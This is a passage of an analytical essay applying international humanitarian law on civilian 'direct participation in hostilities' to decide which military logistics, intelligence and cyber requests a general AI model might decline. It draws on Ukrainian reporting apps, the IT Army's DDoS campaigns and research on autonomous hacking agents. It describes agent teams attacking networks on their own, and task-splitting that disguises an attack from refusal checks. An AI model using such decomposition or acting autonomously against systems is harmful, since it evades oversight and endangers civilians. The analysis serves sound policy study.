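Parks also judged whether participation was direct by how important the work was. In legal advice for the US Army in 1999 on civilian contractors who worked alongside the troops, he thought that those who collected rubbish or supplied water at a base were clearly not participating. A contractor who came into the theatre of operations to support or operate a weapon system might be open to attack because her work was so important. Parks would usually have judged that importance from the attacker's side, by how much the work mattered to the enemy force. He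 kept to this view after he adopted the word "direct".

Watts thinks importance explains the treatment of scouts better than directness does, because many steps separate a scout's report from any harm. That is a fair point against the one-step rule, but the integral-part rule already covers scouts who report to an attacking force. A test based on importance differs from Melzer's mainly in logistics, where a task may be vital to an army without being part of any particular attack.

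### The Israeli list and the American factors

In *Targeted Killings* (2006), a case about the army's killing of suspected terrorists, Israel's Supreme Court held that such suspects were civilians, whom the army could attack only while they took a direct part in hostilities. But it interpreted "direct" broadly. *On Target?* (2007), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls the court's definition "novel and expansive".

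The judges worked largely by example. They counted the following people as direct participants:

- someone who collects intelligence on the army, whether or not it concerns the hostilities;
- someone who drives fighters to or from the place where hostilities are happening, or takes ammunition to the place from which they will use it;
- someone who operates the fighters' weapons, supervises their operation or provides service to them, at any distance from the battlefield.

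The court also counted people who order such acts as direct participants. In its view, indirect participation included selling food or medicine to fighters, providing general strategic analysis or general logistical support, donating money, and distributing propaganda.

Much of this matches Melzer's results, including the treatment of money and of ammunition on its way to the guns. The court and Melzer differ on intelligence and weapons. Melzer would look for a link to a particular operation, whereas the court counted a person who services weapons as a direct participant, however far she is from the fighting. Two years later, in the *Strugar* case, the appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took nearly the opposite view, listing specialist advice on the correct maintenance of weapons as an example of indirect participation.

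The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual lists considerations that may be relevant, which a lawyer weighs in context, rather than a fixed test. They include how much the act harms the enemy, how closely it is connected to the hostilities (in time and place, for example), and whether its purpose is to advance one side's war aims at the other's expense. The remaining two, which are closer to Parks's approach, are the act's military significance to the side it helps and whether the activity is traditionally military, a category that includes logistical support for combat.

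The Manual treats some acts as direct participation that Melzer would exclude. Under the Manual, an act can qualify if it contributes effectively and substantially to a force's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Examples include delivering ammunition to the front line and assembling a bomb close to the time or place of its use. The Manual's position on bomb assembly matches Schmitt's. Buying war bonds or working in a munitions factory far from military operations is not direct participation.

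Factors of this kind suit a commander who has lawyers and knows the enemy, but they are hard for a model to apply. To apply them to a maintenance request, the model would have to know how many launchers the army has, how badly it needs them and what the enemy fears most, and a supply officer is unlikely to mention any of this. The Israeli list is easier to apply because much of it depends on the kind of work involved, although the meaning of "general logistical support" is open to considerable dispute.

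### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

Philosophers approach the same problem by asking who is morally liable to attack. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), distinguishes people who make what soldiers need to fight, such as weapons, from people who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. Soldiers need to eat just as everyone else does, and a farmer who feeds them is doing what he would do in peacetime. Walzer accepts that an army may attack munitions workers in the factory but not at home. He is more permissive than Melzer, who would not allow an attack on the workers themselves anywhere.

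In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), Cécile Fabre rejects the distinction between arming soldiers and feeding them. She argues that starving or freezing soldiers cannot kill anybody, so the people who feed and clothe them contribute to the killing as surely as those who arm them. Food enables soldiers to kill even though they also need it as human beings. For Fabre, liability to attack depends on whether a person shares responsibility for an unjust war and how much they contribute to it. She concludes that most civilians are not liable because each contributes so little.

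Fabre's objection is strong if the aim is to trace who contributes to killing. Her reason for sparing most civilians also fits a general model poorly, because one farmer makes almost no difference to a war, but a single model could handle the pay, fuel and spare parts of an entire army. A developer that took this seriously might refuse all work, even on food supplies, for a side whose war it thought unjust. That is a decision about which customers to serve, and the developer could hardly leave it to a model that works on one spreadsheet at a time.

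Walzer's distinction is easier to apply to requests, and it has some intuitive appeal, since many people would feel differently about a model that orders shells than about one that orders food. But a model that followed it would refuse much work that Melzer, Schmitt and the Israeli judges all regard as indirect participation, including all work in a munitions factory.

### Four logistics requests

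Suppose a brigade's staff ask a general-purpose model to calculate this month's pay, schedule next quarter's routine servicing for the brigade's trucks and rocket launchers, and forecast how much diesel the brigade will need that quarter. They also ask it to plan a route for trucks taking shells to a named battery at the front, which is in action and will run out tonight. Applying each standard to the work itself gives roughly these results.

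| Request | Melzer | Schmitt | Israeli Supreme Court | Law of War Manual | Walzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Probably indirect | Needed to live |
| Fleet maintenance | Indirect | Indirect | Direct for the launchers | Arguable | Needed to fight |
| Fuel forecast | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Probably indirect | Mostly needed to fight |
| Shells to the battery tonight | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Needed to fight |

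The legal standards all treat payroll work as indirect support. Melzer lists financial services among the indirect forms, the Israeli court said the same of monetary aid, and Schmitt accepts that contributing funds to a cause is generally indirect. But payments can also be tied to specific attacks. Schmitt mentions civilians in Iraq who were paid for each bomb they planted. If a paymaster asked a model to set tonight's rate for bombs on a particular road, he would be recruiting people for a specific attack, and Melzer treats recruitment for a predetermined hostile act as direct participation.

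The standards also agree that planning the route for the shells is direct participation. Someone else will drive the route, but its only purpose is the delivery, which is part of the battle. Even the experts who disagreed about ammunition drivers in general accepted that taking ammunition to an active firing position was direct participation. They might not agree if the trucks were going to a depot from which several batteries might draw shells later in the week. Melzer would probably call that work indirect, while an American lawyer could argue that it is direct because of its military significance and closeness to the front. A model that receives only two grid references and the weight of the trucks cannot distinguish a delivery to a firing position from one to a depot.

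Fuel is on Melzer's list of indirect supplies, and a quarterly fuel forecast resembles the general logistical support that the Israeli judges had in mind. Under the Manual one could argue that a brigade cannot sustain combat without diesel, but the forecast is only remotely connected to any fighting. Walzer's distinction is hard to apply here because the same diesel powers the armoured vehicles and heats the barracks. If an officer instead asks how much fuel a tank company needs by Thursday to reach a river it has orders to cross, the calculation is part of planning a particular attack and would probably count as direct participation under all of the legal standards.

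The lawyers' disagreement affects refusals most when the task is maintenance. During the ICRC's meetings, experts who favoured judging an act by how critical it was to the violence distinguished between preparing an aircraft for a specific combat mission and scheduled work at a depot. Melzer and Schmitt would both conclude that scheduled maintenance of the launchers is not direct participation, and the British manual says that civilians in military vehicle maintenance depots are not taking a direct part. A model following any of them would draw up the schedule. A model following the Israeli list would do so for the trucks but not the launchers, because the list counts servicing a weapon at any distance. Parks would want to know whether the work brought anyone into the theatre of operations and how valuable the launchers were, which might depend on whether the brigade had one or fifty.

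Schmitt and Melzer would disagree about a different kind of request, in which an attack is close but nobody has yet chosen a specific one. Suppose the staff ask the model to divide two hundred newly assembled attack drones among units that will use them within days. Melzer would probably class this as capacity-building, because it isn't part of a concrete operation. Schmitt would class the allocation as an integral part of the attacks, because they are nearly certain to follow soon and nearby. His view has force here, because the first strike could follow the model's answer sooner than in many operations planned in detail.

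A developer can choose between Schmitt's test and Melzer's without settling the law. If its main worry is that errors will reach a strike before anyone catches them, it has little reason to make its model refuse allocation tasks, since the units still have to find and check their own targets. If it wants its model to stay out of the immediate preparation of attacks, Schmitt's test fits better, but the developer would have to decide for itself how many days count as "soon".

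## Ukrainian civilians who report enemy positions by phone

Someone has to find the enemy before a unit can use its attack drones. In Ukraine, civilians have done some of this work by phone since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A general model could do similar work, such as identifying where someone took a photograph or combining many sightings on one map. Lawyers disagree about how much of the civilians' reporting counts as direct participation in hostilities.

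### e-Enemy and ePPO

The Ukrainian government launched the e-Enemy chatbot (*yeVoroh* in Ukrainian) in March 2022. People log in through Diia, a state app that they also use to file tax returns and renew passports. According to Insider's *Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops*, the chatbot, which runs on the messaging service Telegram, then asks whether they saw the troops themselves, when they saw them, how many there were, what kind they were, and whether they were on foot or in vehicles. Users can add photos and video, and the system records the location. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe’er and Vera, 2025) explains that the material goes into a prosecutors' database as possible evidence of crimes, and that the army also uses it to attack Russian positions.

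By late 2024 Ukrainians had used the chatbot more than 628,000 times, according to Podolyak's *Ukrainians sent 628+ thousand messages via eVorog chatbot*. Ukrinform's *“Public intelligence”: Minister praises Ukrainians for using chatbot to help troops* gives a later figure of 674,000 people, but this probably counts uses, as the earlier total did. In March 2025 people were still sending hundreds of reports a week, according to Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025).

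The second tool, ePPO, is for reporting aircraft, missiles and drones. The Ukrainian developer Technari released it in October 2022. The user picks the type of object from a menu, points the phone at the object and presses a button. The phone then sends its own location and the object's direction. According to Perepechko's *The “ePPO” application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*, air-defence officers see the report on their maps within two to seven seconds, and software predicts the object's path. On 22 October 2022 a crew shot down a Kalibr cruise missile after several people reported it. Small Wars Journal's *Citizen Sensors* (2026) gives totals of more than 4 million reports by December 2025 and more than 850,000 verified users in 2026.

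Reports about ground forces usually take longer to reach anyone who can shoot. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, runs a chatbot separate from e-Enemy. Ilya Vitiuk, the head of the SSU's cyber department, said the chatbot had received over 100,000 reports. His staff checked them with drones and other intelligence, compared them with satellite data and passed them to the artillery. He said the artillery then made several hundred effective hits on large convoys.

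### Tactical and strategic intelligence

Kubo Mačák, a legal adviser at the ICRC, applies Melzer's three tests to reporting apps of this kind in *Will the centre hold?* (2023) and concludes that most reports do not amount to direct participation.

Mačák thinks many of these reports fail the threshold of harm test because they are too general or insignificant. The ICRC's experts generally agreed that a civilian who merely answers questions from passing soldiers is not participating directly, and Mačák treats an answer typed into an app the same way. In his view, information meets the threshold only if it is essential to a specific military operation. This is stricter than Melzer's wording, under which the size of a military harm hardly matters, and it moves part of the causation test into the threshold test.

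Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff disagree with Mačák about the threshold. In the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022), they say there is "no question" that using ePPO meets it. They argue that the act only has to be likely to affect Russian operations, so a report counts even if the air-defence crew already knows about the missile or has nothing to fire at it.

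A report does no harm until somebody acts on it, so direct causation depends on the integral-part rule. Mačák would count exact coordinates for a particular target if they are part of a coordinated operation to attack it, but not general military information, however useful. The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare already drew this distinction when they counted the transmission of military information "for the immediate use of a belligerent" as "hostilities".

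Lawyers often describe this as the difference between tactical and strategic intelligence. A message that three rocket launchers are parked behind a school is tactical, because a battery in range could fire on them within minutes. An estimate of how many launchers Russia will build next year is strategic. It may influence the whole campaign, but it leads to harm only after someone plans an operation and finds a target, so it is closer to capacity-building.

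Mačák argues that passing on even tactical information counts as direct participation only if the sender provides it for a specific attack. Otherwise, he argues, displaced people arriving at a camp could lose their protection by telling officials where they had seen enemy troops, as could a civilian air traffic controller who reports approaching warplanes. France and Germany have also tied direct participation to tactical information for an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a wider view. It calls gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own army an "unambiguous example" of direct participation. Mačák considers this too broad.

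Whether a report has a belligerent nexus depends on its purpose. Mačák says that information meant to help civilians take shelter or evacuate would not meet the test. In the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), Schmitt reaches the same conclusion about Sentry, an app that warned Syrians of air strikes. He contrasts it with ePPO, which was meant to help the armed forces defend against attacks. According to Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* (2023), ePPO also began to warn its users of nearby threats in August 2023. This probably wouldn't change Schmitt's view of ePPO, because he accepts that one act can have several purposes and the reports still go to air-defence crews.

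The tests are much harder to apply to an actual e-Enemy report than to an imagined one. Early in the war, Russian vehicles carrying missile launchers drove into a neighbourhood in southern Ukraine, and residents of almost every flat reported them, according to the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. If gunners used those reports to fire on the vehicles, even the redundant ones may count as direct participation, much as the work of each of several lookouts at an ambush does. If nobody used them for an attack, they may only have been evidence for a prosecutor. The residents could hardly have known how their reports would be used. In April 2024 Fedorov's ministry asked people in occupied Crimea for the locations of Bastion coastal missile systems, the places where they refuelled and the personnel who maintained them. The location of a refuelling point might be used in a raid the next day, or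 never. The published totals of reports and hits do not show which report led to which hit.

### How many people a wide reading would expose

Hathaway and colleagues disagree with Mačák's view that most reports fall short of direct participation. They think that someone who reports the enemy through e-Enemy or ePPO is participating directly on both narrow and broad readings of the law, at least for the moment or two it takes. They worry mainly about how long the loss of protection lasts. On the narrow reading, it ends once the user has sent the report. On the broad reading, which they associate with the US Department of Defense, it might begin when she downloads the app and, if she reports repeatedly, continue until she gives up reporting for good. They point out that Diia is on about nineteen million phones, and fear that the broad reading could make a vast portion of Ukraine's civilians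 lawful targets.

That number overstates the danger. ePPO is a separate download that uses Diia only to verify identity, according to Mezha.Media's *ePPO a mobile application for informing about cruise missiles and kamikaze drones* (2022), and many people with Diia have presumably never opened e-Enemy. Schmitt and Biggerstaff, who favour a fairly broad reading of direct participation, would not normally count someone who has merely downloaded ePPO as a direct participant. But they would let the enemy attack regular users between reports. Since ePPO's totals average nearly five reports per verified user, this could still expose a very large number of people to attack. The people they live with would also be at greater risk.

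Soldiers may also act on mere suspicion. In the village of Motyzhyn, Russian troops executed Hennadiy Merchynskyi after they found pictures of their tanks on his phone. That killing was unlawful however narrowly direct participation is defined, because IHL forbids executing a civilian in the enemy's hands. Mačák adds that merely carrying a phone with militarily useful information on it is not direct participation. He fears that if states encourage civilians to report, soldiers will become more suspicious of everyone with a phone, including people who are only calling to tell their families to leave.

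The case for a wider reading rests on what the reports achieve. Shahed drones are small, fly low and contain little metal, so they are often hard to detect by radar, but they are slow and loud enough for people on the ground to notice. Someone who reports one does much the same job as the volunteers of Britain's Royal Observer Corps, who reported German bombers in the Second World War. Schmitt and Biggerstaff call it "operationally unworkable" to restore such a person's protection after every report. If she stops reporting and the enemy doesn't realise it, they would have her bear the risk of a mistake, as Schmitt does in other doubtful cases. They still think enlisting the entire population should raise particular concerns.

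The military value of an ePPO report is a good reason to count it as direct participation. Mačák's conclusion about most reports fits e-Enemy better than ePPO, which feeds air defences within seconds. But military value is a much weaker reason to let Russia attack a woman on Thursday because she reported drones on Monday and Tuesday, since those drones are gone by then and she may never see another.

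### Why a developer could draw the line wider

Most of Mačák's reasons for a narrow test concern people who might be killed, so, like Melzer's worry about Schmitt's wider test, they don't apply to a model. If a developer's rule counted translating a refugee's account of troop movements as direct participation, the model would decline and an official would have to find an interpreter, but the refugee would be no less safe.

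A developer could therefore drop Mačák's requirement of a specific attack and have its model refuse to give an army the current position of enemy troops or equipment, whether or not anyone has mentioned a strike. This rule would be close to the Tallinn experts' view. It would also be easier to apply, because it is often clear from a request that it concerns a current military position, but the model rarely has information about what the army plans to do next.

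Some of the humanitarian argument remains, because refusals can also lead to deaths. Suppose Ukrainian air-defence crews used a general model to predict a cruise missile's path from phone reports. The prediction would be an integral part of shooting the missile down, which harms a Russian operation, so the model would decline even under a narrow version of the adapted test. The missile might then hit a block of flats. A developer would have good reason to make an exception for intercepting missiles and drones in flight, but the exception would not follow from the three tests, because stopping an enemy attack is also military harm.

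A wider rule would also affect more civilians unless the developer limited it to military users. Journalists and war-crimes investigators often need to know where someone took a photograph, and a family deciding which road to take may need to know where the tanks are now.

### Five intelligence requests

If a brigade intelligence officer asks a general model to summarise a month of news reports about the enemy's recruitment, the model should answer. The summary might eventually help her side, but it is strategic analysis and doesn't meet the test's causation requirement. Calling the material "news" doesn't determine whether the model should answer, though, because a request to summarise this morning's social media posts about convoys on one road is a request for the convoys' positions.

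She next asks for a translation of a captured manual for a rocket launcher. The translation will probably help the army fight launchers of that type, which makes it capacity-building. Even a developer with the wider rule could allow it, because the manual doesn't reveal where any launcher is. The answer changes if she says a team is about to attack a particular launcher and needs the page on its weak points.

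In her third request, she asks the model to work out where an undated photo of a launcher beside a church was taken. Harm is possible, and the nexus is likely because she works for an army at war, but causation is uncertain because the launcher may have left months ago. An investigator could upload the same picture to find out who shelled a village. Without other signs of an attack, the adapted test gives no clear reason to decline. The date matters less if the photo shows something that cannot move, such as a command bunker, and a developer using the wider rule might have its model decline to locate that.

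The officer could also crop the photo and not say what it is for. Schmitt considers a similar case involving Premise Data, a company that paid contributors around the world for simple tasks such as taking photographs and also did work for the US government. He thinks contributors with no reason to know of a military purpose would keep their protection, even if their data helped an army. That exception spares people who don't know what they are part of. A developer has no such reason to make the same exception for a model, and could instead look for signs of military use across an account's requests.

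If the officer says that a scout took the photo an hour ago, the choice of rule matters more. On Mačák's reading, the location is still not enough without a link to a specific attack. But the launcher may well still be there, and the SSU's account shows how a sighting can become an artillery target after a few checks. Under the wider rule, the model would decline if it can find locations well enough for its answer to be useful. If a frightened resident sends the same photo, the purpose is different, but the model cannot verify who is asking. It could tell her that the launcher is north of the town, which would help her choose a way out, without giving coordinates precise enough for a gunner.

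Finally, the officer asks the model to combine sightings from phones, drones and intercepted radio messages into a live position for an enemy column. The request clearly meets the harm and nexus criteria, and it clearly meets the causation criterion too if a battery is waiting for the result. The wider rule would cover the request even if no one has ordered a strike. Each witness may have contributed only a rough direction or a time, but the model would supply a position accurate enough to fire at, before anyone has put the column on a target list.

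The same calculation can be used to warn people. ePPO restricts some of its data to the military but gives users about ten minutes' notice before a drone is expected overhead. A developer could allow the warnings and block the targeting data if it controlled where each output went. It lacks that control in an ordinary conversation, and the officer could get much of what she wanted by asking about one photo at a time and marking the answers on a map herself.

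## The IT Army of Ukraine and attacks run by AI agents

Ukraine also recruited civilians to attack Russian computers. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Fedorov, the digital minister, wrote on social media "We are creating an IT army" and linked to a Telegram channel where volunteers would find their tasks. Most volunteers did simple work that a general model could now help with. Researchers have since built systems of AI agents (models that plan and run commands on their own). These systems can break into computers after a person states only a goal. Lawyers could argue about whether that person takes a direct part in hostilities, but a developer has to decide whether its model should do the work.

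### How the IT Army chose and attacked its targets

The channel's first task was to attack 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites, according to *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022). The usual method was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website or server so much traffic that it slows down or goes offline. The channel's administrators picked the targets and, Lawfare reports, posted a list two or three times a week. Other Telegram groups copied the lists, sometimes within minutes.

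Volunteers needed little skill. By 2024 they could install a kit that ran attacks in the background while they used their computers (Euromaidan Press, 2024). The channel also posted leaderboards to keep them interested.

The number of people who took part is hard to determine. The channel peaked at 307,165 subscribers in March 2022 and had fallen to 172,810 by the time of an HCSS report (2023), but anyone could subscribe, including people who only wanted to watch. A member who goes by "Ted" told Euromaidan Press that between 3,000 and 10,000 volunteers were active at any time, with a core team of about 50.

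Most of the targets were civilian. In March 2022 the channel posted the website of ASNA, a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies. In May it targeted the state system that certifies and taxes every bottle of alcohol, and a Russian newspaper reported that producers could not ship their products for the holidays. Banks, food delivery services and shops were also on the lists. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the group claimed responsibility in June 2024 for the largest DDoS attack in history, which hit Russian banks. But the disruption rarely lasts long. In The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*, Ted accepts that the attacks won't win the war but hopes they will wear people down and cost Russian companies money.

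The IT Army also has an in-house team that carries out more complex operations, some of them destructive. Soesanto thinks the team probably consists of Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel. Any soldiers among them are combatants, so the tests for civilians do not apply to them.

### Pharmacies, railways and the ICRC's rules for hackers

A volunteer who helps take a pharmacy's website offline is probably not participating directly in hostilities. The attack doesn't affect the Russian army and is unlikely to kill anyone or destroy anything. Greipl and colleagues question whether DDoS attacks on civilian infrastructure and companies cause enough harm to meet the threshold. They also doubt that disrupting civilian government services far from the fighting has a belligerent nexus. Mačák's contrasting example is an attack on a railway company's network that stops trains from carrying military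 equipment. That attack would meet the threshold because it interferes with the enemy's operations.

But the volunteer who attacks the pharmacy may well be breaking the law, because IHL forbids directing cyber operations against civilian objects. A model that followed only the adapted test would therefore refuse to help stop the trains but might help take the pharmacy offline. The developer's ordinary rules against hacking would have to prevent it from helping with the pharmacy attack.

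The ICRC's *Eight rules for “civilian hackers” during war, and four obligations for states*, which its advisers Rodenhäuser and Vignati first published in October 2023, addresses volunteers like these. Under its rules, they must not attack civilian objects, medical and humanitarian facilities, things that people need to survive, such as drinking water installations, or dams, nuclear power stations and other sites that could release dangerous forces. They must not use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian systems alike, and when they attack a military target they must do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians. The rules also forbid threats meant to terrorise civilians and incitement to break IHL, and hackers must follow them even if the enemy does not. States must not encourage violations and are responsible for hackers who act on their instructions.

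The rule on incitement comes closest to a rule for models, because it also bars hackers from sharing technical details that would help others attack civilian institutions. A developer that adopted it would have its model refuse to write a tool for flooding the pharmacy's website with traffic.

### Where the Tallinn experts disagreed

Rule 97 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the law on direct participation to cyber operations. *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber* (Wallace, Reeves and Powell, 2021) explains that the manual's experts generally accepted Melzer's three tests but often disagreed about how to apply them.

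The disagreement that matters most for AI models concerns malware. The Tallinn experts agreed that identifying weaknesses, or designing malware to exploit them, in order to enable an attack is direct participation. They also agreed that a civilian who puts malware on the open internet is not participating directly, even if someone later uses it against the enemy. They disagreed about someone who supplies malware knowing that it will be used in an attack, but not when or where. Greipl and colleagues, who compare malware to munitions, would not count that person as a direct participant, nor people who find unknown flaws and share them with a party to the conflict. Their view may be compatible with the Tallinn experts' if the experts meant flaws in a particular target.

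A model that writes attack code for a stranger does much the same job as the supplier, but usually knows even less about the attack. A developer does not have to wait for lawyers to agree, because attack code is also dangerous in peacetime.

The experts also disagreed about how long participation lasts when an attacker plants a "logic bomb", code that lies dormant until a set date or event. Most treated the whole operation as one period of participation, running from the planning until the attacker stops playing an active role. A minority thought that planting the code and later activating it were separate acts, and that the attacker was protected from attack in between. The experts were also divided on two older questions, whether civilians who participate repeatedly regain protection between acts (the "revolving door") and how to treat doubtful cases.

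Wallace and colleagues think that Melzer's one-step rule suits cyber operations badly because each effect sets off the next. In December 2015 an attack on a Ukrainian power grid first affected the company's computers, then the equipment they controlled, and finally 225,000 customers, who lost electricity. Wallace and colleagues prefer the American approach of judging each case in context. But their objection may take "one step" too literally. A landmine also works through a series of mechanical stages, yet Melzer counts laying one as causing the harm directly.

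### A script, a supervised agent and an agent system left alone

Cases are harder when a machine makes decisions along the way. Saito and colleagues examine three such scenarios, assuming that each meets the tests of harm and nexus.

In the simplest case, a volunteer launches a script that a model drafted, and so causes the harm directly. In another, a hacker runs an agent that proposes each step of an attack and waits for her approval. Saito and colleagues base this scenario on a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities after reading their public descriptions. The agent may suggest steps the hacker would never have thought of, but she still decides whether to take them, so the paper concludes that she also causes the harm directly. It also warns that approval becomes a weaker safeguard as systems get better at framing the options, since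 someone who approves forty steps she doesn't understand is deciding very little.

In the remaining scenario, a hacker tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider. She sets some operating limits, launches the system and leaves. Over the next hours or days, one agent plans the work and gives specialised tasks to others, and the system adapts to the defences it meets. Saito and colleagues know of no volunteer who has done this in the war, but the technology exists. Research from 2024 showed such a team exploiting previously unknown flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of them on its own.

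Saito and colleagues argue that neither form of direct causation covers the hacker who leaves. Her act does not meet the one-step rule because the system makes a long series of decisions between the launch and the harm, all after she has gone. She decided that there should be harm of a certain kind, but not which machines to attack, by what means or when.

In their view, the integral-part rule fails for two reasons. It links the work of several people in one operation, such as the crew of a drone strike, but only one person is involved here. It also requires a concrete and coordinated operation. A drone strike has a target, a time and assigned roles before anyone contributes to it, whereas the agents work out their operation as they go.

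If both rules fail, the hacker's act counts as indirect, like weapons research or financing. Saito and colleagues think this result conflicts with the purpose of the law, because she has deliberately sent a system to attack a military target. They add that it would be unclear when she loses and regains protection, because the system performs the individual acts and there is no continuing human conduct to show when her participation begins and ends.

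### Five levels of instruction

Saito and colleagues propose measuring how much of an operation a person decides when setting up the system. They call this "goal-specification granularity" and divide it into five levels.

| Level | What the person decides | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, the method and every step | Nothing of substance; it carries out the plan |
| 2 | The target and the general type of method | The particular technique |
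| 3 | The target | The method |
| 4 | A limited area, such as one installation | The targets within it and the methods |
| 5 | Only the objective | The targets, the methods and how to carry them out |

The levels classify the instruction given to the agents, so the same agents could run at any level. They don't cover what happens afterward, such as whether a person approves each step. According to the paper, the legal tests can be applied without difficulty at Levels 1 and 2, and are more open to dispute but still manageable at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, nobody has specified a concrete operation to which the integral-part rule could apply.

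The paper's choice of Level 5 for the hacker who leaves is questionable, because she names the organisation she wants to attack. That looks more like Level 4, where the paper considers the existing law workable. Naming one company may be hard to distinguish in practice from naming a military supply network, since a large company can have hundreds of sites.

Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI agents record the level of each deployment, because current safety evaluations and access controls do not. They concede that this would miss people who run agents on their own computers, as volunteer hackers probably would.

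### Whether launching agents is like releasing a worm

One could object to Saito and colleagues that worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, already raise this problem. Someone who releases a worm plainly causes the damage, even though she does not know which machines it will reach. Saito and colleagues answer that a worm, like a mine, only carries out decisions that a person wrote into it, while the agents make new decisions using information they gather after the person has left.

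This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously break the causal link. Once the hacker has launched her agents, no one else has to act for the harm to occur, whereas a rifle does no harm until someone other than its maker fires it. If the agents are tools, she has attacked the logistics provider with unusually flexible ones. If they are more like subordinates, she resembles a commander who orders an attack and leaves the details to others, and Melzer counts the commander of a drone strike as a direct participant. Saito and colleagues reject the comparison with subordinates because the Interpretive Guidance classifies only people. But if the agents are not participants, it is hard to see why their decisions should break the causal link between her and the harm.

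Nor does the law always require a settled plan, as Melzer's example of loading bombs for a mission with no chosen target shows.

The problem of timing also seems manageable. Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that a civilian may lose protection when she starts a time-delayed cyber operation. Many would limit the loss to the period when she controls the operation's deployment or effects. On that view, the hacker participates from the time she starts setting up the agents until she can no longer stop or redirect them.

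The difference between agents and worms matters more for what the hacker can foresee. A programmer can, in principle, work out from a worm's code what it will do to a machine it reaches, but the hacker cannot know whether her agents will disable the provider's military shipments or a system that also serves a hospital. Under the ICRC's rules, hackers should research the effects of an operation beforehand and stop if they don't understand the possible consequences. She could hardly follow these rules after leaving. This is a strong reason to think her attack may be unlawful, but a weaker one to think she took no direct part in it.

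### What the levels suggest about refusals

Saito and colleagues do not discuss when a model should refuse, but one can infer from their levels that it has more reason to do so when the person specifies less. At Level 1 the model carries out a person's plan. At Level 5 it chooses the target, method and timing, which in a human team would be the work of an analyst, a planner and an operator. The model therefore has the strongest reason to decline when it would make most of the harmful decisions itself, which is also when the person's legal position is least clear.

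The adapted test supports this inference. If the model itself runs the command that shuts down an enemy system, the harm follows in one step, however the law classifies the person who launched the model. A person is also less likely to catch a mistake or consider the danger to civilians before the harm occurs.

The adapted test would have the model decline to carry out someone else's complete plan for an attack on an enemy base. Even though a person made the decisions, the model's work would still be part of a specific operation. The levels are more useful when the purpose is uncertain. A wrong guess about a user's motives may do limited damage if he asks about one weakness in one program, but if he asks a team of agents to find a way into a company's network by any means, it could mean that the model itself has carried out an attack. A developer could reasonably require more evidence of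 a legitimate purpose for the broader request.

Unlike a worm, a model can also decline partway through. It takes in new information as it works and may come across signs that a supposed test network belongs to a foreign army. Developers therefore need to train models to stop during a task as well as to refuse at the start. This is harder when several agents share the work, because a planning agent may give each of the others a piece that looks harmless. Saito and colleagues make a similar point about users, who can disguise a broad goal by splitting it into a chain of requests. Classifying the goal reliably requires looking at the whole chain.

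### Four cyber requests

Suppose an army technician asks a model to install security updates on the army's logistics network. Mačák treats strengthening existing defences as capacity-building, so the model should help. Some of the Tallinn experts would have counted maintaining the defences of military systems as direct participation, reasoning that whatever strengthens one side weakens the other. Mačák objects that this reasoning would also cover workers in munitions factories far from the front, whom lawyers generally regard as protected.

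The answer is less clear if the enemy is attacking the network at that moment. Greipl and colleagues think that defending military networks against cyber operations could amount to direct participation, and blocking the attack frustrates an enemy operation. As with intercepting missiles, a developer would have good reason to make an exception. The exception need not cover "hacking back", which means attacking the computers the attack came from. Mačák thinks hacking back could meet the threshold of harm, but restoring a system after the attack has ended would not.

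The technician might instead ask how a recently published flaw works and which versions of a program it affects. The model should answer, because administrators need this information to decide what to fix first, and the explanation isn't part of any particular operation. If he then asks for code that exploits the flaw in a named enemy system, the model should decline, because writing that code is close to creating the malware that the Tallinn experts agreed was direct participation.

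Security testers also break into systems, but with the owner's permission and to find weaknesses before an attacker does. This work does not meet the harm element of the adapted test because the owner wants it done and it damages no party's military capacity. But an attacker can claim to have permission too. A genuine test normally has a written scope that lists the systems the tester may touch, and the model could ask for it and decline to touch any others. However, a scope can be forged, and the model often cannot check it.

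Developers' own cyber rules also depend on permission. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans breaking into computers and networks for malicious purposes, but the company supports searching for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. Developers can also check the customer instead of relying on the wording of a request. Saito and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave major software firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Such vetting can establish who the customer is, but it doesn't prove that the owner has consented to every later test.

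A request to disable the system that controls fuel at an enemy base meets every element of the adapted test. Losing the fuel would harm the enemy's operations, and the purpose is to help one side against the other. If the model ran the attack, the harm would follow in one step. If it wrote a plan for somebody else to carry out, the plan would also meet the test because it would be part of a specific operation. The model should decline whether the user names one machine or asks it to cut off the enemy's fuel. In the second case, the model would also have to choose among depots, some of which might supply fuel for ambulances or home heating.

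An IT Army volunteer and an army officer would get the same refusal, although IHL does not prohibit either from attacking military assets. The ICRC (2023) accepts this for civilian hackers.

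## Target selection with AI in the 2026 Iran war

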